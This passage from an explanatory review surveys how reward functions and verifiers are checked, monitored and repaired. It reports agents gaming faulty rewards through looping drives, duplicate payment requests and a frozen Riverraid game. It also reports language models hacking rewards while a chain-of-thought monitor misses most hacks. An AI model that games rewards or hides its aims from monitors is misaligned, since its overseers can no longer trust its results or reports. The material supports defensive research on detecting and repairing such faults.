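| Intersections with a blocked view (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive, for driving in crowds (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

(For LeTS-Drive, the paper prints −515.71 for the crash, but its stated reward and speed give −2,342, and only this value leads to the risk threshold it reports.)

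The first three reward functions rank the crash higher because the car earns so much for speed or distance before it. Under the CIRL reward, a car at 60 km/h earns 60 every tenth of a second, so in less than a fifth of a second it earns enough to offset the penalty of 100 for hitting another vehicle. Discounting wouldn't help, because CIRL's discount factor of 0.9 per step gives a collision 30 seconds away practically no weight. One of the seven failures is less serious than it looks, because that reward function was for a racing video game.

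The other two reward functions in the table rank the drives correctly, but they may still accept too much risk. The third check finds the probability $p$ of arriving safely at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrive}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}),$$

where $G$ is the return. For the intersection reward, $p$ is 0.835, so the agent should drive even if it has a 16% chance of crashing. On a route of about 20 metres, this works out at one collision every 0.11 km.

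LeTS-Drive has the strictest reward function of the nine, and its threshold is one collision every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues estimate that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes roughly once every 2,000 km. The comparison is rough because a kilometre of crowded crossings is harder to drive than an ordinary one, but that would hardly account for a factor of 2,000.

A realistic collision penalty may stop the agent from learning. An untrained agent crashes often, so it may learn to stand still and never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value during training. CATS also raised its smoothness penalty during training, for the same reason.

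### A small driving reward, checked by hand

Suppose a delivery car has to drive ten blocks (1 km). Each block toward the destination earns a reward of 1, each block away from it earns 0, and arriving earns another 10. A collision earns -3 and ends the episode. Rewards are not discounted.

Arriving is worth 20 and staying parked is worth 0. A crash after five blocks is worth $5 - 3 = 2$, so the reward function fails the second check. Any penalty above 5 corrects the order, but the accepted risk depends on how far above 5 it is:

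| Collision penalty | Crash halfway | Driving is as good as parking at |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | (even a certain crash is better than parking) |
| 50 | −45 | one collision per 2.75 km |
| 40,000 | −39,995 | one collision per 2,000 km |

With a penalty of 50, the break-even value of $p$ is $45/65$, or 0.69. That means 2.25 safe trips for each crash, plus the half-trip that ends in the crash. Matching the strictness of the estimate for the drunk teenager would take a penalty 4,000 times the arrival bonus, which few designers would guess.

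Neither check finds the loop in this reward function. The car can drive one block forward and one block back for a net gain of 1. If each block takes one step and the episode lasts at most 60 steps, the best plan is to go back and forth for 50 steps, which earns 25, and then drive to the destination for another 20. The car arrives on the last step with a return of 45, compared with 20 for a direct trip. Subtracting 1 for each block the car drives away from the destination removes the gain.

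If the designer can list the states and transitions, a program can search for loops whose rewards add up to more than zero. It treats each transition as an arrow labelled with its reward, then reverses the signs and applies a standard shortest-path method such as the Bellman–Ford algorithm. The designer still has to compare the reward from repeating each loop with the reward from finishing the task.

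The search also needs the rules for ending an episode. The CIRL reward gives nothing for arriving, and arrival ends the episode. A car that drives a 1 km route at 60 km/h earns 36,000 in one minute. If it kept driving at that speed until the six-minute time limit, it would earn 216,000, minus any penalties for steering against its navigation commands. The roundabout reward formula has the same weakness, since the car earns 1,225 for the 25-second trip and could earn 2,450 by driving for the full 50 seconds. However, the episode ends if the car strays more than 2 metres from its route, so it can't stay on the roundabout. Someone who read only the reward formula would miss this rule, which is a good reason for the eighth check.

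All these checks require someone to think of the right comparison or build a model small enough to search. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other framework for validating reward functions. According to the review, checking by hand whether a reward function encourages unwanted behaviour is impractical in a domain as complex as driving.

### What happens when experts write rewards

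All eight driving teams that described their process wrote a reward function, trained an agent, and adjusted the reward until they liked the result. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. They then watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, do the same in a small test task.

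In this task, called Hungry Thirsty, an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the true reward is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can't eat while thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. The participants set four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings. They had an hour, and the designers of the ten best agents earned a bonus.

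Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each submitted reward function and discount factor, and compared its score with that of the best policy for the true reward. Even in a tiny grid, 83% of the designers' submissions led to the right behaviour when food and water were close together, but only 47% did when they were far apart.

One participant assigned a reward of −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for having only one of these needs, and 1 for having neither. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.45 per step. If the food is 3 steps away, walking there and eating earns about 0.6 per step by a rough calculation, so the agent eats. If the food is 9 steps away, the agent often gets thirsty on the way and has to turn back. This lowers its average to about 0.35, so staying at the water is the better policy. The participant had noticed that a positive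 reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep an agent at the water.

Most participants (83%) judged how good each state was, saying something like "it's best to have neither need, so that gets the highest reward", while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Judging states without considering this accumulation is the same mistake as treating a means as an end. Almost all participants (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn the task from the true reward.

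### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Trial and error can also produce a reward function that works with one algorithm and fails with another. Booth and colleagues call a reward function *overfit* if it does better than some alternative in the setting where the designer tested it, but worse than that alternative across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

How well a reward function works can depend heavily on the learning algorithm's settings. Researchers trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions for the Hungry Thirsty task and ranked the functions by the true reward that the agents collected during training. They then repeated this with different settings and compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a $\tau$ of 0.07, and changing the learning rate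 gave 0.11.

Four algorithms agreed about as little when compared on 107 reward functions that participants had written. The highest $\tau$ for any pair of algorithms was 0.25, and four of the six pairs were between −0.08 and −0.01. One reward function led to a total score of 232,055 with DDQN and only 107 with A2C.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because each score averages only 10 runs and many of the reward functions may be almost equally good. The scores also count everything collected during training, so a reward function can rank low just because the agent learned slowly. But in one test with 1,000 runs per setting, the same reward function scored several times higher at a discount factor of 0.8 than at 0.99. Sowerby and colleagues had found rewards that made one kind of Q-learning agent learn quickly. These results suggest that those rewards may not do the same for other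 agents.

In the study with participants, 15 of 22 designers (68%) submitted a reward function that was overfit by a looser definition, meaning they had tried another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One designer dropped a reward function that scored 138,092 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031. The second function's rewards were much larger, up to 100 instead of 1, and the test kept the algorithm's settings fixed, so the size of the rewards may explain part of the drop. The study also covers only one task. Even so, a designer who changes algorithms should test the reward function again. Checks that use only the reward function and the environment are safer because they don't depend on how an agent learns.

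### Comparing two reward functions with EPIC

If designers have a second reward function they trust, they can compare the two directly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains why this can be better than training an agent and watching it. Bad behavior may come from the training rather than the reward, and even if the agent behaves well, the reward may be wrong about states the agent had no reason to visit. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C, but a learned reward function ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C instead of B.

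Subtracting one set of rewards from the other isn't enough, because shaping and scaling change the numbers without changing the best policy. Gleave and colleagues therefore developed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Its first step removes any potential-based shaping by replacing each reward with

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

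The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from distributions the designer chooses. Raising the potential of $s'$ increases the reward for arriving there but lowers the average reward for leaving it, and the two changes cancel.

A world with two states, A and B, shows how this works. Take $\gamma = 0.5$ and draw states uniformly. The first reward function gives 1 for every step that ends in B. The second adds shaping, with a potential of 0 in A and 2 in B. The third gives 1 only for moving from A to B:

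| Move | Reward for being in B | The same with shaping | Reward for reaching B | First two after step one | Third after step one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| A to B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| B to A | 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| B to B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.125 |

The first two look very different but become identical. The second step then normalises the results and measures how far apart they are, using their correlation $\rho$ over a chosen set of transitions, the *coverage distribution*:

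$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number doesn't affect it. The distance between the first and third reward functions is 0.53, although they differ for only one move out of four. That difference is serious because it changes the best behavior from staying in B to repeatedly going back and forth.

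*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that EPIC is a *pseudometric*, meaning it can give two different reward functions a distance of zero. A designer wants this if both functions produce the same best policies.

### The choice of transitions

A small EPIC distance limits how much return an agent can lose by training on the wrong reward function. If $R$ is the true reward, the loss is at most

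$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}.$$

$\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the typical size of the rewards. $K$ is large enough that no transition is more than $K$ times as common under either reward function's best policy as in the coverage distribution. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and every reward is 1 or −1. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, so no agent can lose more than 200. Even with $K = 1$, the bound is 1,600 times the distance, so it is useful only if the distance is below 0.125.

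Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where an agent has to go round a wall to a goal. They compared several learned reward functions with the true one, using transitions from a policy that moved at random, an expert policy, and a mixture of both. They also built a trap called Mirage, which equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way state, where it pays more than the goal:

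| Reward function | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert policy | Distance, mixture | True return after training | True return with the wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from labelled rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
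| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC correctly predicted which learned reward functions would train good agents, even after the researchers moved the wall. But with transitions from only the random policy or only the expert policy, Mirage scored better than any of them, although it led to some of the worst agents in the test. Neither policy visited the faulty state often enough to affect the score. The mixture of the two policies did visit it often enough, because the expert part got around the wall and the random part then wandered off the direct path.

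A designer who doesn't know where a fault lies can't be sure that a sample of transitions covers it. But sampling very widely can mean evaluating a learned reward on transitions outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises this objection to the first step of EPIC.

### What STARC adds

*STARC* (2023) identifies two weaknesses in EPIC's guarantees. The first is that the bound compares the loss with the size of the rewards, while a designer wants to compare it with how much the agent could have gained. If every policy earns between 1,000 and 1,001, a loss of 1 is small compared with the rewards, but it is the most any policy could lose.

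Two reward functions can rank all policies the same way and still have an EPIC distance above zero. EPIC removes the effects of shaping and scale, but not those of a third harmless change, redistributing reward among an action's possible next states.

STARC distances remove this too, but doing so requires the environment's transition probabilities. The method then divides each reward function by its size and takes half the distance between the results. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, a value near 0 means that the two reward functions rank policies in almost the same order, and a value near 1 means almost the opposite order. The distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, so a large value is evidence of a problem.

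Gleave and colleagues argued that no distance between reward functions can give a lower bound on loss in every environment. For example, if the agent's actions have no effect, even training on the opposite reward function causes no loss. STARC avoids this problem by measuring the distance for one environment. A designer who expects the environment to change may therefore prefer EPIC, whose bound covers any environment that the sample of transitions represents well enough.

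Both methods need a reference reward function. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing several learned reward functions and looking for a large group that agree. Such agreement is weaker evidence than a match with the true reward, because reward functions trained on similar data may share an error.

Designers can also check a reward function against people's rankings of behaviour. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between sets of trajectories. It warns that the result may mislead a designer if the stated preferences don't match what the person believes.

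### Testing a verifier like any other software

When the reward comes from a verifier, a program that decides which answers are correct, checking the reward means looking for faults in that program. *Fuzzing*, a standard way to test software, uses a program to generate many awkward inputs and record what happens. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied fuzzing to verifiers for mathematical answers, tool calls (structured requests that a language model sends to other software) and short programs.

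Ray wrote a deliberately faulty verifier and a stricter one for each type, gave both the same answers, and looked for wrong answers that only the faulty one accepted:

| Type of answer | Wrong answers per run | Accepted by the faulty verifier | Accepted by the strict verifier | Repairs that helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 83% | 0% | Requiring a clearly marked final answer |
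| Tool calls | 500 | 87% | 0% | Checking the values as well as the format |
| Programs | 100 | 56% | 0% | Checking returned values and adding hidden tests |

These percentages don't measure how common such faults are, because Ray planted the faults and wrote test answers to match them. The zeros mean only that the strict verifiers passed this test.

Ray also tested three existing open-source checkers. One, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 answers that the test counted as wrong. All ten contained the right value but didn't mark it as the final answer, so whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants to reward. A second, stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 test answers, compared with 90 for math-verify. The third, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but only because it couldn't read any of them, so its rate of wrongful acceptance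 is misleading on its own.

Ray tested whether training would exploit the faults by having a very simple learning program choose among fixed answer templates. With the faulty mathematics verifier, the program reached an average reward of 0.97, but only 17% of its answers were correct. With the strict verifier, its average reward was 0.91 and 91% of its answers were correct. The experiment shows that reward feedback can lead to these errors, but it didn't use a language model, so it doesn't show how quickly one would learn them. The tests on access rules also showed that a verifier's error rate is a poor guide to how much damage training on it would do.

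### Checking that nothing else changed

A verifier can confirm that an agent did its task and still miss damage to something else. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) looked for this problem in the benchmarks AppWorld, where agents operate simulated everyday apps, and WorkArena, where they fill in forms and order items in business software.

The method comes from *mutation testing*, in which programmers plant errors in software to see whether its tests catch them. Abrich started with a correct run of each task and changed one thing. Some edits left work undone or entered a wrong value. Others completed the task but also changed something nobody had asked for. A separate check of the stored data then showed whether each edit had a bad effect, since repeating an action sometimes does nothing.

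| Edit | AppWorld | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | Rejected 168 of 168 | Rejected 84 of 93; the other 9 were harmless |
| Unrequested change | Accepted 6 confirmed duplicates in 48 runs | Accepted 36 of 36 extra form entries |

In AppWorld, the edit repeated the last action that changed data. In 33 of the 48 runs, the tests passed but the repeated action added nothing the separate check could count. The six confirmed errors came from two of the 16 task types in the audit. In one of those task types, the agent sent a coworker the same payment request twice, and the tests passed because they didn't count the requests.

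WorkArena does check for extra entries, but evidence of the change could disappear before the verifier ran. Checking after every step helped, though it still missed 8 of 24 edited runs. The faults in AppWorld and WorkArena were both easy to repair. In AppWorld, a verifier that counted the new records rejected all six duplicates. In WorkArena, one that kept the evidence outside the page caught all 12 edited runs. The repaired verifiers still accepted every correct run in these tests.

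Three published training methods compute their rewards from AppWorld's tests and train on 90 tasks, three of which are of the payment type. An agent that sent the duplicate request would get full reward under these methods. A single request earns just as much, so training wouldn't push an agent toward sending duplicates, but it wouldn't correct an agent that already sends them either.

Agents sometimes repeat this action. In AppWorld's published baseline runs, 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request repeated the same call. All 29 failed, while 89 of the other 220 succeeded. These runs were on different tasks from the affected ones, so they don't show how often a duplicate would earn full reward.

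The audit gives no overall error rate, because Abrich wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' code. In WorkArena, 48 of the 84 planned comparisons produced no usable result, and the other 36 covered only two types of form. Abrich also runs a company that makes tools for checking whether automated actions had their intended effect. But the audit's code and evidence are public, and a concurrent study that Abrich describes supports its findings. In that study, the verifiers of three benchmarks rejected 100 of 110 harmful edits, and all ten they missed changed something outside the task.

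The methods differ in what they need, and each leaves some faults for the others to find:

| Method | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing chosen trajectories | The reward formula, the rules for ending an episode, and human judgement | Wrong preferences and too much tolerance for risk | Behaviour that nobody thought to compare |
| Searching for positive reward cycles | A list of states and transitions | Loops, including unexpected ones | Faults that don't involve a loop |
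| Computing the best policy | A complete model of a small environment | Any fault that changes the best policy there | Faults that appear only in other layouts, and problems with learning |
| EPIC | A reference reward and a sample of transitions | Differences that go beyond shaping and scale | Faults in states that the sample rarely includes, and faults in the reference |
| STARC | A reference reward and the transition probabilities | Differences that change the ranking of policies | Faults that appear only in other environments, and faults in the reference |
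| Fuzzing a verifier | The verifier and test answers of known quality | Wrong decisions on the types of answer tested | Other types of answer, and how much damage training would do |
| Editing correct runs | A correct run, an environment that can be reset, and a separate check of the result | Unfinished work and unrequested changes | Kinds of edit that nobody tried, and how often agents make these errors |

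## Detecting side effects after training and repairing the reward

The training reward rises both when an agent gets better at its task and when it gets better at exploiting a fault in the reward function. The boat that circled in the lagoon had an excellent reward curve even though it was exploiting such a fault. Moya and colleagues proved that, for verifiers, no monitor restricted to the training record can distinguish the two cases. A designer therefore needs evidence that was not used to compute the reward.

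### Evidence from outside the reward

The delivery car from the previous section is a simple test case. Under its faulty reward, the best plan was to drive back and forth for 50 steps and then go to the destination. A designer could look at the trained car in several ways:

| Evidence | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Training reward | 45 per trip, compared with 20 for a direct trip |
| Share of trips that arrive | 100%, the same as for a direct trip |
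| Journey time | 60 steps instead of 10 |
| Log of each reward component | 35 for progress and 10 for arriving, on a route only ten blocks long |
| Recording of one trip | The car turns back again and again |
| Comparison with an ordinary route planner | The planner never turns back |

The arrival rate doesn't reveal the fault, even though it is a held-out measure, meaning one that the reward doesn't include. Journey time reveals it, and so does the component log, without any new measurement. Legitimate progress on a ten-block route can't earn more than 10, so a higher progress total in the log indicates the fault.

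*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives the same advice for language models. If the reward rises while the score on a separate evaluation falls, the developer should first check the reward components and the model's behaviour. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The separate evaluation also has to be large enough. Verma describes one with 36 examples that gave a different ranking when expanded to 500.

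Watching individual runs can reveal faults that don't show up in averages. Pan and colleagues trained agents to fly a plane in Riverraid for as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game ran on, so they could survive without shooting or flying. The proxy had looked harmless because larger networks earned more true reward.

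Other faults are hard to see even in a recording. In the pandemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one. It kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, which looks like good policy. But the early restrictions were politically harmful because they came before the public could see any sign of an outbreak. A reviewer who wasn't already considering political harm would probably have approved the policy.

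### Automatic detectors

Nobody can watch every run, and Pan and colleagues found that true return could drop suddenly without warning, so in 2022 they proposed automating part of the monitoring. In their test task, Polynomaly, a detector is given a trusted policy of moderate quality and must determine whether another policy is aberrant. It should flag a policy when the true return starts to drop and raise few false alarms about harmless policies. They built the task for the traffic and pandemic simulators and published several simple detectors as a starting point.

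This kind of comparison requires only one policy that the designer trusts, not the true reward. In the traffic task, cars merge from the ramp under the trusted policy and stop on it under the policy that exploits the reward, so their commands differ clearly. But a policy much better than the trusted one will also behave differently, so a person may still have to decide whether a change found by the detector is bad.

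Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built a larger system with six detectors and applied it to 15,247 episodes from 15 environments. Four detectors look for impossible scores, unusual sequences of actions, odd patterns in the reward, or interference with the program that computes the reward. The other two compare the proxy reward with the true reward, one using their ratio and the other their correlation.

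Removing either of those two lowered the system's $F_1$ score from 0.800 to about 0.76, while removing any other lowered it by at most 0.013. But a designer who can compute the true reward for every episode could plot it and would have little need for a detector.

Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes and agreed well with one another. Shihab and colleagues used their own detectors to label the other 13,091, counting an episode as hacking if at least three detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular and report accuracy only for the expert-labelled episodes. On those episodes, precision (the share of flagged episodes that contained hacking) was 78.4%, and recall (the share of hacking episodes that the system flagged) was 81.7%.

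The experts found hacking in 21.3% of their episodes, or about 459. The system therefore caught about 375 of these, missed 84 and raised about 103 false alarms. Precision would be much lower where hacking is rare. If only 1% of episodes contained hacking and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 10,000 episodes would produce about 82 correct alarms and 600 false ones, a precision of 12%.

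The 21.3% is not a typical rate of hacking either, because three of the environments were built to provoke it. Shihab and colleagues tuned the detection thresholds on the same expert-labelled set they used to compute the scores, though they held out whole combinations of environment and algorithm for testing. The paper also gives two values, 0.808 and 0.863, for the same overall measure of accuracy. The results suggest that several weak signals work better together than alone, but the exact figures are a poor guide to how well the system would perform in other settings.

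In a separate experiment in the same paper, dense rewards reduced hacking by 18.7% over 600 runs, and closer alignment with the true objective reduced it by 31.2%. Dense rewards created loops in some other cases, but a dense reward that tracks the true objective gives the agent less reason to look for something else to exploit.

### Reading a language model's reasoning

Developers can also look for evidence in the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. A second model can read this reasoning for signs that the first is pursuing something other than the task. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) tested how well this works when the training reward is wrong.

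They trained pairs of models from the same starting point. The control model trained on a true reward, and the other, which they call misaligned, trained on a reward that favoured different behaviour. Both saw the same prompts, so nothing in the prompt gave the difference away. There were three starting models, with about 20, 30 and 120 billion parameters, and three tasks:

| Task | True reward favours | Faulty reward favours | Hack rate, control | Hack rate, misaligned |
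|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Staying within the limit | Exceeding the limit | 0 | 100% |
| Score two responses that people liked equally | Equal scores | A higher score for the response from Google's Gemini than for the one from Anthropic's Claude | 0 | 93–100% |
| Write a program | Passing all ten tests | Passing some tests and failing others | 11–15% | 59–67% |

The monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, received the task's purpose, the prompt and the written reasoning, but not the final answer. It flagged only 18% of the outputs in which a misaligned model hacked its reward.

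Yan and Hewitt also report two scores that account for false alarms. The simpler one multiplies the share of the misaligned model's outputs that the monitor flags by the share of the control model's outputs that it does not flag. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flags half of all outputs at random scores 0.25. The average was 0.17. The other score measures whether the monitor flags actual hacks, adjusted for those the control model also produces, and its average was 0.13. Both averages are below 0.25 because the monitor missed most hacks, not because of false alarms.

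On the first task, misaligned models could write three times the permitted length after reasoning about how to stay within the limit. On the second, the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response. On the programming task, the monitor did best when the reasoning contained a draft program it could check. In some runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which left the monitor nothing to check. Replacing a weaker monitor with GPT-5.6 Luna raised the two scores by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average.

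All three faulty rewards contradicted the task, so the models' reasoning may have just followed the prompt. To test this, Yan and Hewitt repeated the first task without the word limit in the prompt. The monitor's scores fell for two models and rose for the largest, whose reasoning listed many topics to cover, a sign of a long answer. The monitor can therefore fail even when the reward doesn't openly contradict the prompt.

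In the experiments, the scores stayed low while hacking became common. This differs slightly from the title, which suggests that the reasoning was easy to monitor at first and became harder to monitor later. The experiments also concern only the reasoning. Counting the words in the answers would have caught every hack on the first task, so reading a model's reasoning can't replace checking its output.

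### Treating the written reward as evidence

A reward needs repair once a designer finds a side effect, but Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, suggested building in some protection beforehand. Designers usually test a reward in a few environments and adjust it until the agent behaves well there. The written reward is therefore good evidence about what they want in those environments, but weak evidence about anything those environments didn't contain.

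The method describes each path $\xi$ by a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of cells of each terrain it crosses. A reward function is a list of weights, one per feature. If the true weights are $w^*$, the designer writes the weights $\tilde w$ with probability

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,]\big),$$

where $\xi$ is the path that an agent trained on $\tilde w$ takes in the *training* environment. The designer is likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour there, and $\beta$ sets how reliably. Bayes' rule then turns this around and gives the probability of each possible $w^*$, given what the designer wrote.

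Suppose a robot can reach its target in training by crossing either four cells of dirt or two of grass. Dirt has a weight of −1. The designer gives grass a weight of −3, so the robot takes the dirt route (−4 against −6). With a grass weight of −1, it would have crossed the grass. If these are the only two grass weights the designer can choose and $\beta = 1$, a designer who minds grass writes −3 with probability 0.88, and one who doesn't mind it writes −3 with probability 0.12. If both kinds of designer were equally likely beforehand, the written weight makes it 88% likely that this one minds grass.

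Now the robot meets a terrain that the training map did not contain. The designer gave it no weight, so the written reward counts it as 0. But any other weight would have led to the same behaviour in training, so the written reward is no evidence about it. If −20, 0 and 20 were equally likely beforehand, they still are. The robot can take a shortcut over two cells of dirt and one of the new terrain, or a detour over six cells of dirt:

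| Route | Written reward | If the terrain is worth −20 | If it is worth 0 | If it is worth 20 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −2 | −22 | −2 | 18 | −2 | −22 |
| Detour | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

The robot takes the shortcut if it follows the written reward or maximises its average reward over the possible weights. To avoid this, it has to plan cautiously as well as recognise that the weight is uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the path whose worst-case reward is highest, which here is the detour.

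The method was tested in a grid called Lavaland, where the new terrain was lava. Robots using the method avoided the lava reliably when they had a separate feature for each terrain. When the terrain was visible only through 50 noisy measurements, they still did better than robots that followed the written reward. The task became much harder when a classifier trained on the familiar terrains first sorted each cell into one of them, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target. In another version, lava gave the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. The two sensors had always agreed in training, so the robot couldn't tell which one the designer had meant it to rely on, and it went to a target that matched on both.

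The results of worst-case planning depend on where zero is set. If the features are shifted so that one option has a value of 0 under every candidate reward, the robot picks that option unless an alternative is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring each path against the robot's average behaviour in training.

The main drawback, as the table shows, is that the robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. It takes the detour even though the new terrain might be worth 20. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes one close to the true reward, and it has to solve many planning problems to compare them. Asking the designer about the new terrain would often be better than avoiding it, and the paper describes such questions as the next step.

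### Repairing a reward with comparisons

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* develops a method that does ask. Preference-based reward repair (PBRR) keeps the designer's proxy and learns a correction $g$ to add to it. It also needs a *reference policy*, such as one copied from a few human demonstrations. It repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the proxy plus the current correction, which starts at zero.
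2. Record several runs of this policy and several of the reference policy.
3. Ask a person which run is better in each pair of one from each policy.
4. Fit the correction again to all the answers so far.

There are two ways to correct a pair that the proxy ranks wrongly. The program can raise the reward for the better run or lower the reward for the worse one. PBRR favours the second, because reward hacking usually means that the proxy gives too *much* reward to something. It minimises

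$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}} \;+\; \lambda_1 \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{proxy right}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] \;+\; \lambda_2 \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{proxy wrong}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big],$$

where $g(\tau)$ is the total correction along run $\tau$. The first term measures how badly the corrected reward fits the answers. The second discourages changes where the proxy already ranked the pair correctly, and the third discourages changes to the better run where it didn't. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink as more answers come in, so strong evidence can override both preferences.

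A choice between four options shows the effect:

| Option | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 10 |
| C (reference policy) | 4 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 3 |

The agent first picks A, but the person prefers C. After this one comparison, PBRR repairs the reward function by lowering the reward for A to below 4, so B, the best option, now has the highest reward. If PBRR had instead raised the reward for C above 10, the agent would have copied the reference policy and never tried B.

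The method can fail in the same example if D is really worth 12. The agent moves to B as before, and the person and the proxy both rank B above C. Nothing prompts a further correction, so the agent never tries D.

### How well the repair worked

The paper compared PBRR with other methods on the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks, with nine runs per method. A program answered the preference comparisons using the true reward, with some random error. After the first two corrections, PBRR was well ahead of every other method in three of the tasks and tied in traffic with a method that learned a reward from scratch. No other method beat it at any later point.

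The tomato task shows why learning from scratch was harder. The true reward counts a tomato only on the agent's first visit. After 1,800 comparisons, the from-scratch method had been trained on many pairs in which the run that visited more tomatoes was better. It learned to reward the agent whenever the agent was in a cell with a tomato, so the agent stayed at a single tomato. The comparisons covered full runs and were mostly correct, but they were consistent with both the wrong rule and the right one. Marklund and colleagues described the same error of rewarding the means instead of the end.

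Another method in the comparison also learned a correction to the proxy, but without using the reference policy. Its agent headed for the sprinkler, which the proxy wrongly rewarded. The runs the method compared differed only in how many tomatoes the agent passed on the way, so the correction raised the reward for that part of the grid and the agent never explored the rest.

PBRR worked about as well when a randomly initialised network replaced its usual reference policy. It depended more on the proxy reward. When a random network replaced the proxy reward, PBRR didn't recover good behaviour in the tomato task, because there was no useful reward to repair.

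The number of comparisons is small only relative to the other methods. Each round used 361 in the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. Most comparisons covered full runs of up to 300 steps, which a person would find slow and difficult to judge. In the tomato task, performance clearly fell when the randomness of the answers was doubled, so that a pair previously judged correctly 90% of the time was judged correctly only 75% of the time. No people took part, so the cost and accuracy of real answers are unknown.

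The paper also proves two kinds of guarantee. One limits the total return lost over $T$ rounds of learning to an amount roughly proportional to $\sqrt T$, so the average loss per round shrinks toward zero. This limit requires the return to be a linear function of known features and PBRR to sometimes explore the policies it is most uncertain about. The experiments used a version without this exploration, so the limit doesn't apply to them.

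The other guarantee does cover that simpler version. If retraining produces the same policy twice in a row, that policy is at least as good as the reference. This holds because the person has already compared its runs with the reference runs, the corrected reward agrees with every answer, and the policy is the best one for that reward. The proof assumes that the answers contain no errors, cover every possible pair of runs, and reflect how far each run falls short of the best possible behaviour. The simulated answers in the experiments did not meet these conditions. The guarantee is also weak if the reference is a random network.

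### Why a repaired reward needs another audit

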